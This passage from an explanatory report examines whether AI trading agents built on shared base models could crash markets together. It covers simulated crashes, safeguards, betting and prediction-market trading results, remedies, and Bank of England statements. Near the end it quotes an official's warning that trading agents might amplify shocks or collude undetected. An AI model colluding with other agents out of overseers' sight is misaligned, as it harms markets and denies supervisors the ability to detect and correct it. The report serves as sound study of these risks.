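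This is a shared reaction rule, meaning that the agents respond to the same event in the same way, whether or not they share a belief about what an asset is worth. Portfolio insurance in 1987 was a reaction rule that people wrote deliberately. DeepSeek's reaction rule was a tendency of the model, and its users would have discovered it only by testing how the model trades when prices fall.

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, shows mathematically how much damage a reaction rule can do without any belief about value. In the simplest version of the model,

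return this period = β × direction of the last return + news

where the direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. If most traders follow the trend, β is positive. If most trade against it, β is negative.

Suppose β is as large as a typical piece of news. In a market of trend followers, after one fall, the price falls again unless the next piece of news is unusually good. That happens about 16% of the time, so a decline lasts on average 1/0.16, or about 6.3, periods. In a market of traders who bet against the trend, the price falls again only 16% of the time, so a decline lasts about 1.2 periods on average.

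Yet these two markets have the same volatility, trading volume and number of bad periods. Rises and falls are equally common in both, and only their order differs. A regulator can tell the markets apart by counting how often a fall follows a fall, but not by monitoring only the size of price moves. By Aldridge's formula, about 27 periods are enough to be 95% sure in this example. If traders' reactions are only a tenth as large as typical news, it takes about 2,700 periods.

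Market makers can steady such a market by taking the other side of the trend followers' trades. In the model, they stay as long as the spread compensates them for the risk. When the amount of trend-following money passes a threshold, they all leave together, and they return only after it has fallen well below that threshold. The model describes exchanges that set prices by a fixed formula, as many cryptocurrency exchanges do, so the exact thresholds don't carry over to stock markets. But a sudden withdrawal of market makers would fit what Khandani and Lo inferred about August 2007.

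### Why mixing the models barely helped

Wang and Saxena also ran markets in which a third of the agents used each model. After the false headline, markets with 200 mixed agents crashed in 92% of runs, the same rate as with 200 DeepSeek agents. But mixing the models did reduce the price drop after the large outside sale, from 17.3% to 12.8% with 400 agents.

The models' answers to the snapshots explain both results. All three models sold after the headline, so replacing one with another hardly changed how many shares came onto the market. But they reacted differently to falling prices, and Luna's agents did not add to the selling. A mixture of models therefore protects a market only against events to which the models respond differently. Among the seven models Ross and colleagues tested, those from different companies did not agree detectably less than those from the same company, so a builder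 can't assume that switching to another company's model will help.

Giving the agents different instructions made their behaviour more varied, but it also introduced a new cause of crashes. Wang and Saxena told each agent to act as one of five kinds of investor, such as a buy-and-hold saver, a conservative retiree or a momentum trader, who buys rising shares and sells falling ones. DeepSeek's rate of selling after the headline fell from 100% to 67%. With 200 agents, the proportion of runs with a crash fell from 92% to 4%, but with 400, every run still crashed. Luna's agents had previously ignored price falls, but the momentum traders among them now sold in response. With 400 agents, the smaller outside sale then led to a crash in every run.

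### What the crash thresholds depend on

A figure like 200 agents applies only to this simulated market. The share was so thinly traded that selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. With twice as many value traders, 200 agents caused no crashes after the headline, but 400 always did. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a crash rose roughly in proportion to depth. Adjusted for depth, the equivalent of 200 agents crashed the market in at most 24% of runs, while the equivalent of 300 did so in at least 96%.

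In the market that was five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price every time. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of the AI trading accounts the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But to cause such a crash in a real market, all 1,500 would have to own the same share, see the same report, respond to it the same way and decide within a few minutes of one another. The simulation contained only one share, while real accounts hold different ones.

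Timing also made a large difference. When each agent's decision cycle lasted between one and ten minutes instead of exactly four, the orders were more spread out, and the market crashed in only 13% of runs with 400 agents. With 600 agents, however, it crashed in 97% of runs.

The agents followed fixed probabilities measured beforehand, so they couldn't learn that selling after headlines had lost money. Wang and Saxena tested part of this simplification by letting Luna see the simulated price and make each decision live for the ten minutes after the headline. Seeing the price fall did not change Luna's decisions, and the market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and all five runs with 400, the same as before.

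However, each probability came from only nine answers, so the researchers repeatedly redrew those answers at random to see how much the results changed. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the depth of the large crash stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. But the proportion of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The evidence that DeepSeek agents deepen a crash is therefore much stronger than the evidence that Gemini agents do.

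Xia and colleagues note the lack of studies of many agents' combined effect on the market, and describe simulations of this kind as a way to generate hypotheses. That seems the right way to read the crash rates. The simulation gives good reason to think that whole-position orders arriving within a few minutes of each other are dangerous, but the number of agents needed to cause a crash in any real market is still unknown.

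### Halts, limits and pauses

Wang and Saxena then tested several safeguards. The table shows how far the price fell on average with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | After the false headline | With the smaller outside sale | With the larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that stops trading | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
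| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The automatic halt freezes agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. It takes effect at once because it runs outside the language model, whereas a model that needs four minutes to decide would respond after most of the damage was done. The halt prevented nearly all of the harm in each test. It also stopped trading when nothing was wrong, about 0.6 times an hour with DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents, whose own purchases moved the price more.

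The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. This broke the cycle in which falling prices led to more selling. It worked less well in runs with the headline, because many agents sold before they had lost anything. The market still crashed in 6% of those runs.

Stop-loss orders, a more familiar safeguard, made matters much worse. They automatically sell a position when the price falls to a set level. When agents had stop-losses at 3%, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The first automatic sales pushed the price down to other agents' limits, which triggered more sales and pushed it down further. A stop-loss protects an investor who is alone in using it, but when hundreds use the same level, it becomes another shared reaction rule. Both kinds of loss limit respond to the same event, and their outcomes differ entirely because one makes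 the agent stop trading and the other makes it sell.

Requiring a second source before acting on news worked perfectly against the headline, because the simulation assumed that no second source would confirm it. In practice, another outlet may copy the first, as many do with agency stories. When the check failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

The exchange's pause was modelled on a rule for large US stocks. It keeps the price within 5% of its average over the last five minutes, and stops trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. In 300 runs with the false headline, trading never stopped. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average and the limit fell along with the price. During the larger outside sale, which was more abrupt, trading stopped about twice per run and the fall was smaller.

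The halt and the loss limit probably work better in this simulation than they would in a real market. The simulated value traders never run out of money or become unwilling to buy, so the price is bound to recover once the agents stop selling. A halt also stops agents from buying. That did little harm here, but if many buyers in a real market also used agents with the same trigger, halting them all would leave sellers with fewer people to sell to.

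### Similar views of the market inside the models

These experiments compared what agents did, but two models might also be alike in ways that don't show in their orders until a crisis. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) proposes focusing on the similarity of agents' internal representations, the numbers into which a model converts market data before it makes a forecast.

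Qiu and Han's simulated agents are much simpler than language models. Each one converts market data into features and weights them to predict the next return. Two agents with similar features but different weights can make different forecasts on ordinary days. But if neither has a feature that captures some unusual danger, neither can detect it, whatever its weights. Qiu and Han expect such agents to disagree less under stress and to sell together. They also expect the risk of a crash to rise sharply once the agents' features become similar enough, before they are identical.

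To test this, they propose comparing two groups of agents. Forecasts would vary by about the same amount within each group, but the agents in one group would have much more similar representations. Both groups would trade first in a calm market and then through a series of large shocks. If the group with similar representations did worse than the other only during the shocks, that would show a risk that comparing forecasts in calm markets would miss.

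The draft contains a model, a plan for these experiments and hypotheses about the results, but no measurements. It later calls the danger threshold a "finding", although it is still a hypothesis. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) does report measurements from language-model agents, and found that numerical summaries of their plans drifted away from their normal range before losses. This drift could be an early warning that an agent is in trouble, but it measures how plans change over time rather than how similar different agents are.

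## Has correlated overconfidence been seen in live markets?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of correlated overconfidence among AI trading agents in a live market. Agents have lost real money trading, and different models have made nearly the same forecasts from the same public information. But nobody seems to have shown that a group of agents misread the same evidence, each mistook the shared conclusion for its own discovery, and together they pushed a price too far. One likely reason is that agents still manage very little money.

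### Many accounts, little money

In May 2026, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. At the end of September, Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their agents and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, but agents can use the tools to check prices as well as to trade, so the figure is weak evidence of how often they trade.

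Agentic accounts held just over $250 million, about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform, according to a Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Divided among 150,000 accounts, that is roughly $1,700 each. By comparison, The Information reports that Robinhood's automated investing service, which manages portfolios for a fee, had $1.6 billion from more than 285,000 customers by late April, or about $5,600 each.

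Each of Wang and Saxena's simulated agents held $30,000 of one stock, about 18 times the average balance in Robinhood's agentic accounts. The 1,500 agents that always crashed the simulation's deeper market held $45 million in total, or 18% of all the money in the Robinhood accounts. Crashing a thinly traded stock would take less money. In the simulation's basic market, an outside sale of $12 million, about 5% of the money in the Robinhood accounts, lowered the price by 2.6%. If agents are already distorting prices, the effect is most likely to be found in the shares of small companies.

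The amounts could grow quickly, and Robinhood's newer product may make agents more alike. In September the company announced agents built into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that about 29 million customers would have access, and that in a demonstration the user chose among the models GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Luna is free until the end of the year, which will probably steer many customers towards it. The agents also have the same market data by default. A planned feature called Loops will let customers have an agent check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold, so many agents may make decisions at about the same time.

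However, customers have to approve each trade unless they turn this requirement off, so some of these programs are closer to advisers than to trading agents. Waiting for approval would also spread their orders out over time.

The brokers eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase let customers connect agents too, according to Roberts. Professional funds disclose less about what they do. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites a 2026 study by Sheng and colleagues, which found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2% to 4% a year higher than other funds did. Some adopters may only use AI to summarise documents for analysts, and better-run funds may adopt it sooner. Still, an advantage of that size would suggest that the adopters had not yet competed away one another's profits.

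### Four models bet on the World Cup

Betting on football resembles trading on company news in that the evidence is public, the odds serve as a price, and the result soon shows who was right. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches. About a day before each match, the four models received the same prompt, searched the web, and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. They could also stake up to $100 of virtual money. Ding and colleagues settled the bets at bookmakers' odds, and removed the bookmakers' margin from those odds to get the market's implied probabilities.

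All four models named the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and ChatGPT and Grok agreed in every match. The models were right 65% to 68% of the time, and the betting market was right 68% of the time. Given these figures, all four models must have chosen the same wrong result in at least 28 matches. But the market was wrong about as often, so most of these were probably upsets that could not be predicted from public evidence, rather than errors specific to AI. Any four sensible forecasters would also agree often, because most matches have a clear favourite.

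No model beat the market on the Brier score, a measure based on the squared errors of the probabilities, where lower is better. The market scored 0.469 and the models scored between 0.471 and 0.483. On log loss, another common measure, Claude and Grok did very slightly better than the market. Overall, the models seem to have matched the market but not improved on it. Their probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99.

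Gemini mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts. Its stated reasoning was mostly about the teams' attack, defence and recent form, yet its probabilities were close to the market's. It may have seen the odds without citing them. If it didn't, its forecasts show how an agent can mistake public information for an edge, because its own analysis can be convincing without showing that the price already reflects the same information.

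The models' bets differed much more than their forecasts did. In the table, a bet against the favourite is a bet on any result except the most likely one according to market prices.

| Model | Bets | Total staked | Return | Share of bets against the favourite | Return on those bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% | −24% |
| ChatGPT | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% | −14% |
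| Gemini | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% | −12% |
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% | +33% |

A bet on a team has a positive expected profit only if the odds understate the team's chances, however sure the bettor is that it will win. With these bookmakers' margins, a bettor who knows only what the odds already reflect should expect to lose about 5% of the money staked. Claude cited the odds in every forecast and then bet against the favourite more often than on it. It tended to stake more when it was less confident, because it saw these bets as good value. Its own probabilities were almost the same as the market's, so it had little basis for thinking the market was so often wrong.

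Grok made something like the opposite mistake. Its stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence in the result, but only 0.13 with its claimed edge (its own probability minus the market's), so its biggest bets were on clear favourites. This turned out well because in this tournament favourites did better than their odds implied. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned 10%.

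Luck could explain much of the difference in returns. A bettor with no edge could easily lose 18% over 73 bets, many of them at long odds, and Grok's 33% gain comes from only five bets. All four models were underconfident rather than overconfident about their top picks, which came true more often than they had predicted. However, favourites won so often that any forecaster who followed the odds would have looked too cautious.

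The stakes were virtual, so they could not move the odds. Even with real money, the four models would often have placed different bets, despite agreeing on the likely result. High agreement between forecasts therefore does not reliably predict how one-sided agents' orders will be.

### Agents with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The models traded for 57 days from January 12, 2026, making decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, and all six lost money. They had the same instructions, search tool and choice of 29 series of markets.

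| Model | Trades | Return | Contracts held to the end that paid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | −20.0% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 29% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 15% |

Trading costs must account for part of these losses. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee for an order that trades immediately as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. An agent that buys at 50 cents, changes its mind and sells at 48 therefore loses 2 cents on the price and about 3.5 cents in fees, or 11% of its money, even though the event is no more or less likely than before. The models closed between half and five sixths of their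 positions early. But frequent trading doesn't explain all of the losses, since the model that traded least lost the most.

The same six models also traded on Polymarket, another prediction market, from February 9 to March 9, and lost 1.1% on average. Their Kalshi accounts fell by about 12% over most of that period. On Polymarket they could search for any market they liked instead of using a fixed list, which may have helped. They also traded less. One placed no trades and another placed 18.

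Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the models held the same positions, which is the figure that matters most for correlated overconfidence. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather, but the models are unlikely to have all made the same weather bets, because their success rates ranged from 15% to 52%. On February 11, Grok 4.20 lost 9% in a few hours when several related positions went against it at once, and Claude had its worst day, losing 2.6%. The two models may have held some of the same positions, but a single day is weak evidence. The researchers have a record of all 2,916 trades and the models' reasoning, so they could measure the overlap directly.

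The six models had a combined $60,000 on Kalshi, and Zhang and colleagues describe their positions as too small to influence prices. The experiment could therefore show whether agents overrate their edge, but not whether many such agents together move prices.

### The largest claimed edges did worst

The clearest sign of individual overconfidence comes from an agent that traded on Polymarket. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results of 58 trades the agent had proposed, changing only the stakes. Staking $10 on every trade lost 10.7%, while staking the same total in proportion to the agent's claimed edge lost 55.5%.

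Suppose the agent puts one event's chances at 60% when the contract costs 55 cents, and another's at 80% when the contract costs 30 cents. If it stakes money in proportion to the gap between its estimate and the price, it bets ten times as much on the second event, where the gap is 50 points instead of 5. But when the gap is that large, other traders may well know something the agent has missed, so the agent stakes the most money where it is most likely to be wrong. The sample of 58 trades is small, and a few large losses could account for much of the difference. If the pattern is general, many copies of one agent would make it worse, because they would all stake the most on the same errors.

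Other tests had similar results. According to Wang and colleagues, leading models' probabilities on the Prophet Arena benchmark were about as good as the market's, yet the models failed to break even when they traded on them. In PolyBench, which accounts for the orders actually available, most models lost money even when they were confident.

Arora and Malpani tested an older and much smaller model, GPT-4.1 nano, on recorded trading from four Kalshi events. The model placed 603 orders and lost 2.8%, while a program that traded at random placed 45 and lost 0.1%. The model lost more because it traded 25 times as many contracts. Its loss per contract was about 5 cents, compared with about 6 for the random trader. Its prompt instructed it to be conservative and to trade only when it had a clear edge, so it evidently greatly overestimated how often it had one.

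These results support the third link in the argument, that agents trade more heavily than their evidence justifies, at least for single agents in prediction markets. Most of the models tested are several generations old, and newer ones may judge their edge better.

### What a confirmed case would require

Confirming a case would require showing that agents were wrong together, that each treated its conclusion as private information, and that their orders moved the price. Ordinary trade records contain times, prices, quantities and sometimes accounts, but not the base model, the documents an agent read or its reasons for trading. A price that jumps on good news and then falls back is not enough evidence either, because human traders or algorithms that exploit trend followers can produce the same pattern.

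A broker that hosts agents can check for this much more easily, because its customers choose the model inside its app. It could group accounts by base model and compare their orders after each company report with what the shares later proved to be worth, and with the orders of customers who trade without an agent. If agents on one model bought too much after a report and everyone else did not, the model would be a more likely cause than the report.

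Agents' beliefs about other traders are harder to establish, because the agents may not mention other traders in their written reasoning. A broker could adapt the experiment proposed earlier to live accounts by telling a random half of the agents that many others have the same report.

To show that agents moved the price, researchers need cases where agents trade more or less for reasons unrelated to the news. An outage at a model provider would be one such case, since every agent that depends on the provider has to stop. If prices overshot less after news that arrived during outages, that would be good evidence that agents normally contribute to the overshooting. The end of Luna's free period may be another case, because many customers could switch models or stop using agents within a few days.

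Falling profits from trading on news would be weaker evidence of overconfidence, because competition lowers them even if every trader sizes its orders correctly. If traders are overconfident and the price overshoots, late buyers should lose money and anyone who bets on a reversal should gain. The news-reading strategy that became less profitable after 2018 still made money, so its decline is not evidence that traders overreacted.

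Even with good data, a small effect would take time to detect. If agents made prices overshoot by 0.1% after news, and a typical share moved by 2% a day for other reasons, researchers would need about 1,600 separate news events for the average reversal to be twice its standard error. The test of earnings and outlook news in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* covered 143 events.

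## What would reduce the risk, and would a mix of models be enough?

If copies of one base model are too similar, an obvious remedy is to spread agents over more models. Brokers could offer their customers several, or a regulator could limit how many agents run on any one model. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) calculated how much independence this would bring and compared this remedy with others in a simulated market.

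### How much independence a mix brings

Kohli treats an agent's opinion of a share as partly specific to the client, partly common to all base models and partly peculiar to one provider's model. The calculation needs three numbers:

- h is the client-specific share of the variation in opinions.
- c is the share of the remaining variation that all providers' models have in common.
- H is provider concentration, the chance that two agents picked at random use the same provider.

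The opinions of two agents with the same provider have a correlation of 1 − h. With different providers it is (1 − h)c. The average over all pairs is (1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H), and a very large group of agents is equivalent to one divided by that average:

effective number = 1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)]

To calculate H, Kohli uses figures on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had an 80.5% share. H is the sum of the squares of the providers' shares, which is 0.66. With h at 0.4 and c at 0.48, the average correlation is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.49, so millions of agents are equivalent to about two independent ones.

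| Mix of providers | H | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| As in chatbot use, September 2026 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| As in business spending on models, December 2025 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| Ten providers of equal size | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| Perfectly spread | 0 | 3.5 |

No mix can raise the number above 3.5, because changing providers does nothing about the opinions that all the models share.

The inputs are rough. People use chatbots for many things besides trading, so H may be quite different for trading agents. The value of c comes from Ross and colleagues' seven models, and some of the similarity between those models may reflect sound judgement. No data supports the value of h, which affects the result more than the mix does. With today's chatbot shares, the effective number is 1.2 if h is 0 and 6.1 if h is 0.8. Begin and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.68 between copies and 0.40 between different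 small models, which give an effective number of 1.7 at today's concentration and 2.5 with perfectly spread providers. These results are close enough to Kohli's figures to suggest that the general conclusion is sound.

### Crowded shares and market-wide selling

Kohli's market contains 20 large US companies, with returns drawn from real data for 1990 to 2022. Programs manage the clients' portfolios, which together make up 5% of the market in the main runs. The programs follow fixed rules and don't contain a language model. Each one has a target of between 30% and 90% of the client's money in shares, depending on the client, and moves modest amounts into the shares its rules currently favour.

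Many programs also apply automatic risk rules. Half have a volatility target. For a client with 60% in shares, the target is 12% a year, so if the program's estimate of volatility rises to 18%, it keeps 12/18 of the shares and sells the other third. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, under which the program sells half the shares once the portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.

Kohli measures extreme losses by isolating the market movement that the programs cause and finding the five-day fall that only the worst 1% of periods exceed. This fall was 0.62% when the programs held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%. The table shows how each remedy changed this fall, with 95% margins of error.

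| Remedy | Change in extreme losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| More client-specific opinions (h = 0.8) | +6% (±3) |
| Strong random noise in each program's opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| Cap on the programs' total orders | −35% (±4) |
| Spread orders, different settings and cap together | −63% (±4) |

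When the programs' combined orders exceed 20% of normal daily volume, the cap limits them to 10%. It applied on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with spread orders and different settings. The combination had no measurable cost to clients, while the random noise cost them the equivalent of up to 2.3% a year because it made the programs trade far more.

Diversifying providers didn't help because opinions about individual shares mostly move money from one share to another. If a thousand agents sell an airline's shares to buy a carmaker's, the airline's price falls and the carmaker's rises, with little effect on the market as a whole. But when volatility jumps, the agents' risk rules make them sell both, which pushes the whole market down.

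Kohli therefore recommends changing the automatic rules to reduce market-wide selling, and using more varied models and more personal advice to reduce crowding in single shares. The simulation gives little support for varied models, even against crowding. Diversifying providers increased the largest moves in single shares by 1% when the programs' opinions were weak and reduced them by 3% when opinions were strong, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. Combining the changes to the automatic rules cut these moves by 33% when opinions were weak.

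The formula shows why the effect is so small. Going from today's concentration to ten equal providers reduces the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.32, which makes the typical net order about 20% smaller. Because price changes in this market scale with the square root of the outstanding orders, they would shrink by only about 10% even if opinions caused all of them.

### When only one model makes the mistake

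A mix of models was much more useful when an error affected only one provider's model. Kohli made some of the programs too pessimistic for five days, as they might be after misreading the news or receiving corrupted data. When the error affected only the largest provider, which supplied about 80% of the programs, the market fell by as much as 1.05%. When it affected a provider with 40%, the fall was 0.67%, and with 10% it was 0.19%. When the same error affected every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, however many providers there were.

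This test is closer to the thousand-agent case than the main runs are, because it involves a shared misreading. It also shows that how much a mix helps depends on whether the models make the same errors. Claude 3.5 had trouble with red and green, but Claude 3.7 didn't. The false headline in Wang and Saxena's simulation, however, fooled all three of their models, so mixing them hardly helped.

### What produces Kohli's result

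The main finding depends on opinions moving little money. Kohli's programs keep a nearly fixed proportion in shares unless a risk rule changes it, whereas the language models that Wang and Saxena tested usually sold their whole position on bad news. When Kohli made the programs pessimistic about the market, their opinions did lead to market-wide selling, so the finding applies only to shared but weakly held opinions about which shares are better.

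The simulation also starts with almost perfectly synchronised risk rules. Each client's volatility target is 20% multiplied by the proportion of the portfolio held in shares, and the portfolio's volatility is roughly the market's volatility multiplied by the same proportion. The proportion cancels out, so every program with this rule starts to sell when market volatility passes about 20%. Giving clients different settings is therefore bound to help a great deal in the simulation, but there is less to gain if builders already choose different targets.

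A drawdown rule sells shares once a portfolio has fallen by a set amount, such as 15%. A portfolio with 90% in shares reaches that limit when the market has fallen about 17%, while one with 60% in shares reaches it only after a 25% fall. Clients with different portfolios therefore already sell at different times. When all the programs used this rule, varying its settings had no clear effect, but spreading out their orders reduced extreme losses by 34%.

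The square-root rule for prices limits how far selling can feed on itself. With a fixed price move per share, suppose that each 1% fall triggers enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5%. That causes a further 0.25%, and so on:

total fall = first fall / (1 − 0.5) = 2%

If each 1% fall triggered another 0.8% fall, an initial 1% fall would grow to 5%, and if it triggered another 1%, the selling would never stop. Under the square-root rule, each additional sale moves the price less, so such a spiral slows down. Kohli repeated the runs with each share sold moving the price by the same amount, and the combined remedy still cut extreme losses by 62%. In one version where buyers withdrew sharply under stress, one of three markets collapsed without the remedy, and none did with it.

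This market moves in steps of whole days, so it can't show hundreds of orders arriving within four minutes. It also has no one trading strategically against the programs. Professional traders who spotted a crowd of sellers might buy from them, or might sell first and make the fall worse. A 5% share of the US market is also far more than live agents control today.

### Those who worry about shared models

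Other researchers see more danger in sharing base models. *Agentic AI systems and financial stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), which Kohli cites, argues mathematically that investors can't diversify away the risk from sharing them, so someone has to prevent it in advance. In the herding experiment, which Lee also co-wrote, language models followed their own signals more than professionals did. The two results are compatible because the agents in that experiment had separate signals.

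In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann use game theory to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe. Kohli summarises the causes as common data, speed and strategic complementarities, where an action becomes more attractive when others take it too. For example, a lender that expects every other lender to demand its money back has good reason to demand its own first, even if it thinks the borrower is sound.

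Kohli's simulation can't settle this disagreement, because its programs never try to predict one another. If agents do try, knowing that the others are copies could make each one more certain of what they will do, and quicker to act on it. The simulation shows that a mix of models would not stop market-wide selling by automatic rules, but not that a mix would fail against a run. The formula does give a reason to expect only a modest benefit there.

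### Correcting what agents assume about one another

None of these remedies changes an agent's assumptions about other traders. A more direct approach is to tell each agent how many others have probably reached the same conclusion. In the one-round market described earlier, an agent that knows this number, N (counting itself), and the price impact of each share should buy

order = (estimated value − price) / (price impact per share × (N + 1))

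Suppose the gap is $5 and each share bought raises the price by 0.025 cents. A lone agent should buy 10,000 shares. If ten agents each think they are alone, they buy 100,000 shares in total and push the price from $100 to $125. If each agent allows for the other nine, it buys 1,818 shares, and the price rises to $104.55. The rule works even if market makers have misjudged the crowd, as long as the agents measure the price impact correctly.

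The agents' count of how many of them are trading has to be roughly right too. If a thousand agents each assume there are 500, the price goes to about $110, and if they assume 2,000, it goes only to $102.50. They need to know how many agents will trade this share in response to this report, adjusted for how much money those agents have, and that is much harder to find than the number of accounts on a model.

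Nobody appears to have tested this remedy in a trading experiment, and it might backfire when prices are falling. Suppose an agent thinks a $100 share is worth $98 and learns that 999 copies have read the same bad news. If it expects their selling to push the price to $90, it may sell all its shares immediately and plan to buy them back later. If all thousand agents respond to the warning this way, they will cause the fall they expected.

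A price limit is simpler, because an agent that won't sell below $98 doesn't need information about the other agents. But the order may go unfilled, and the limit has to come from an estimate of the asset's value. In Ouyang and Sui's bubbles, the agents also used limits, but based them on what they expected the next buyer to pay.

Builders could also tell agents to expect less profit from trading on public information, without lowering their estimate of what a share is worth. If a share is worth $105 after a report, it is still worth $105 when a million people have read the report. Shao and colleagues tested instructions against double counting and found that a blunt one helped a weak model but made strong models discard useful evidence. That test measured probabilities, and no one seems to have measured how such an instruction affects prices.

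There is slightly more evidence for limiting stakes. The Polymarket agent discussed earlier would have lost far less with equal stakes than with stakes proportional to its claimed edge. But we can't tell from a recalculation of one agent's trades what would happen to prices if thousands of agents used equal stakes.

### Publishing positions and models

Agents can adjust for crowded trades only if someone measures the crowding. Brokers could publish the total position of the agents they host, or label each order with the base model that generated it.

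Kohli proposes a way to measure similarity without revealing any client's trades. Each platform puts its clients' net trades on a common scale and adds them up, and a supervisor sees only the total across all platforms, with some random noise added. This total is enough to distinguish agents that trade independently from agents that trade alike. For a thousand agents, it is typically about 32 if they trade independently and about 837 if their trades have a correlation of 0.70.

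With 100,000 clients and strong privacy protection, the noise typically changed the estimated number of independent agents by only 0.2%. Using the noisy total to trigger the cap on orders worked less well, because the cap then applied on an extra 23% of days. These false alarms disappeared with ten million clients, but they are a practical problem at present because Robinhood has only about 150,000 agentic accounts.

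The similarity of agents' trades was a poor warning sign of market-wide selling. In 240 simulated markets with varied settings, Kohli used data from the first half of each run to predict extreme losses in the second half. The correlation between trades explained 1% of the differences in these losses among markets, and provider concentration explained none. An index that combined market volatility, price impact and the size of swings in the agents' total orders explained 56%. A supervisor who can collect only one set of figures should probably collect the agents' total orders.

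Labels would also show how many agents a faulty model could affect, and let researchers compare how agents on different models trade after the same news. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of disclosure in a market. Publishing positions immediately could do harm, because faster traders could anticipate the crowd's trades and buy or sell first. Giving the figures to supervisors first, and to everyone else after a delay, would reduce that danger.

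### What authorities have said and done

Officials have described the risk repeatedly, but so far they have mostly researched and monitored it. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised it in May 2024 in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), which considered two ways firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that "deep trading agents" might amplify shocks or collude undetected, and that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong.

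In October 2025, Hall told a UK parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, although herding was a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

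The parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this in April 2026 and said it was running simulations that would focus on herding. In its reply to the committee, the Bank described the risks as "likely to increase, potentially rapidly", and said that its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

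Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the fullest account in her June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that agents could amplify volatility in times of stress if they responded similarly to the same triggers. She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes, and asked whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read the speech as a possible change of approach after years in which the Bank had called existing rules sufficient.

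The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, adds that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in an October survey of UK financial firms, about 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so it gives little indication of how many of these agents trade.

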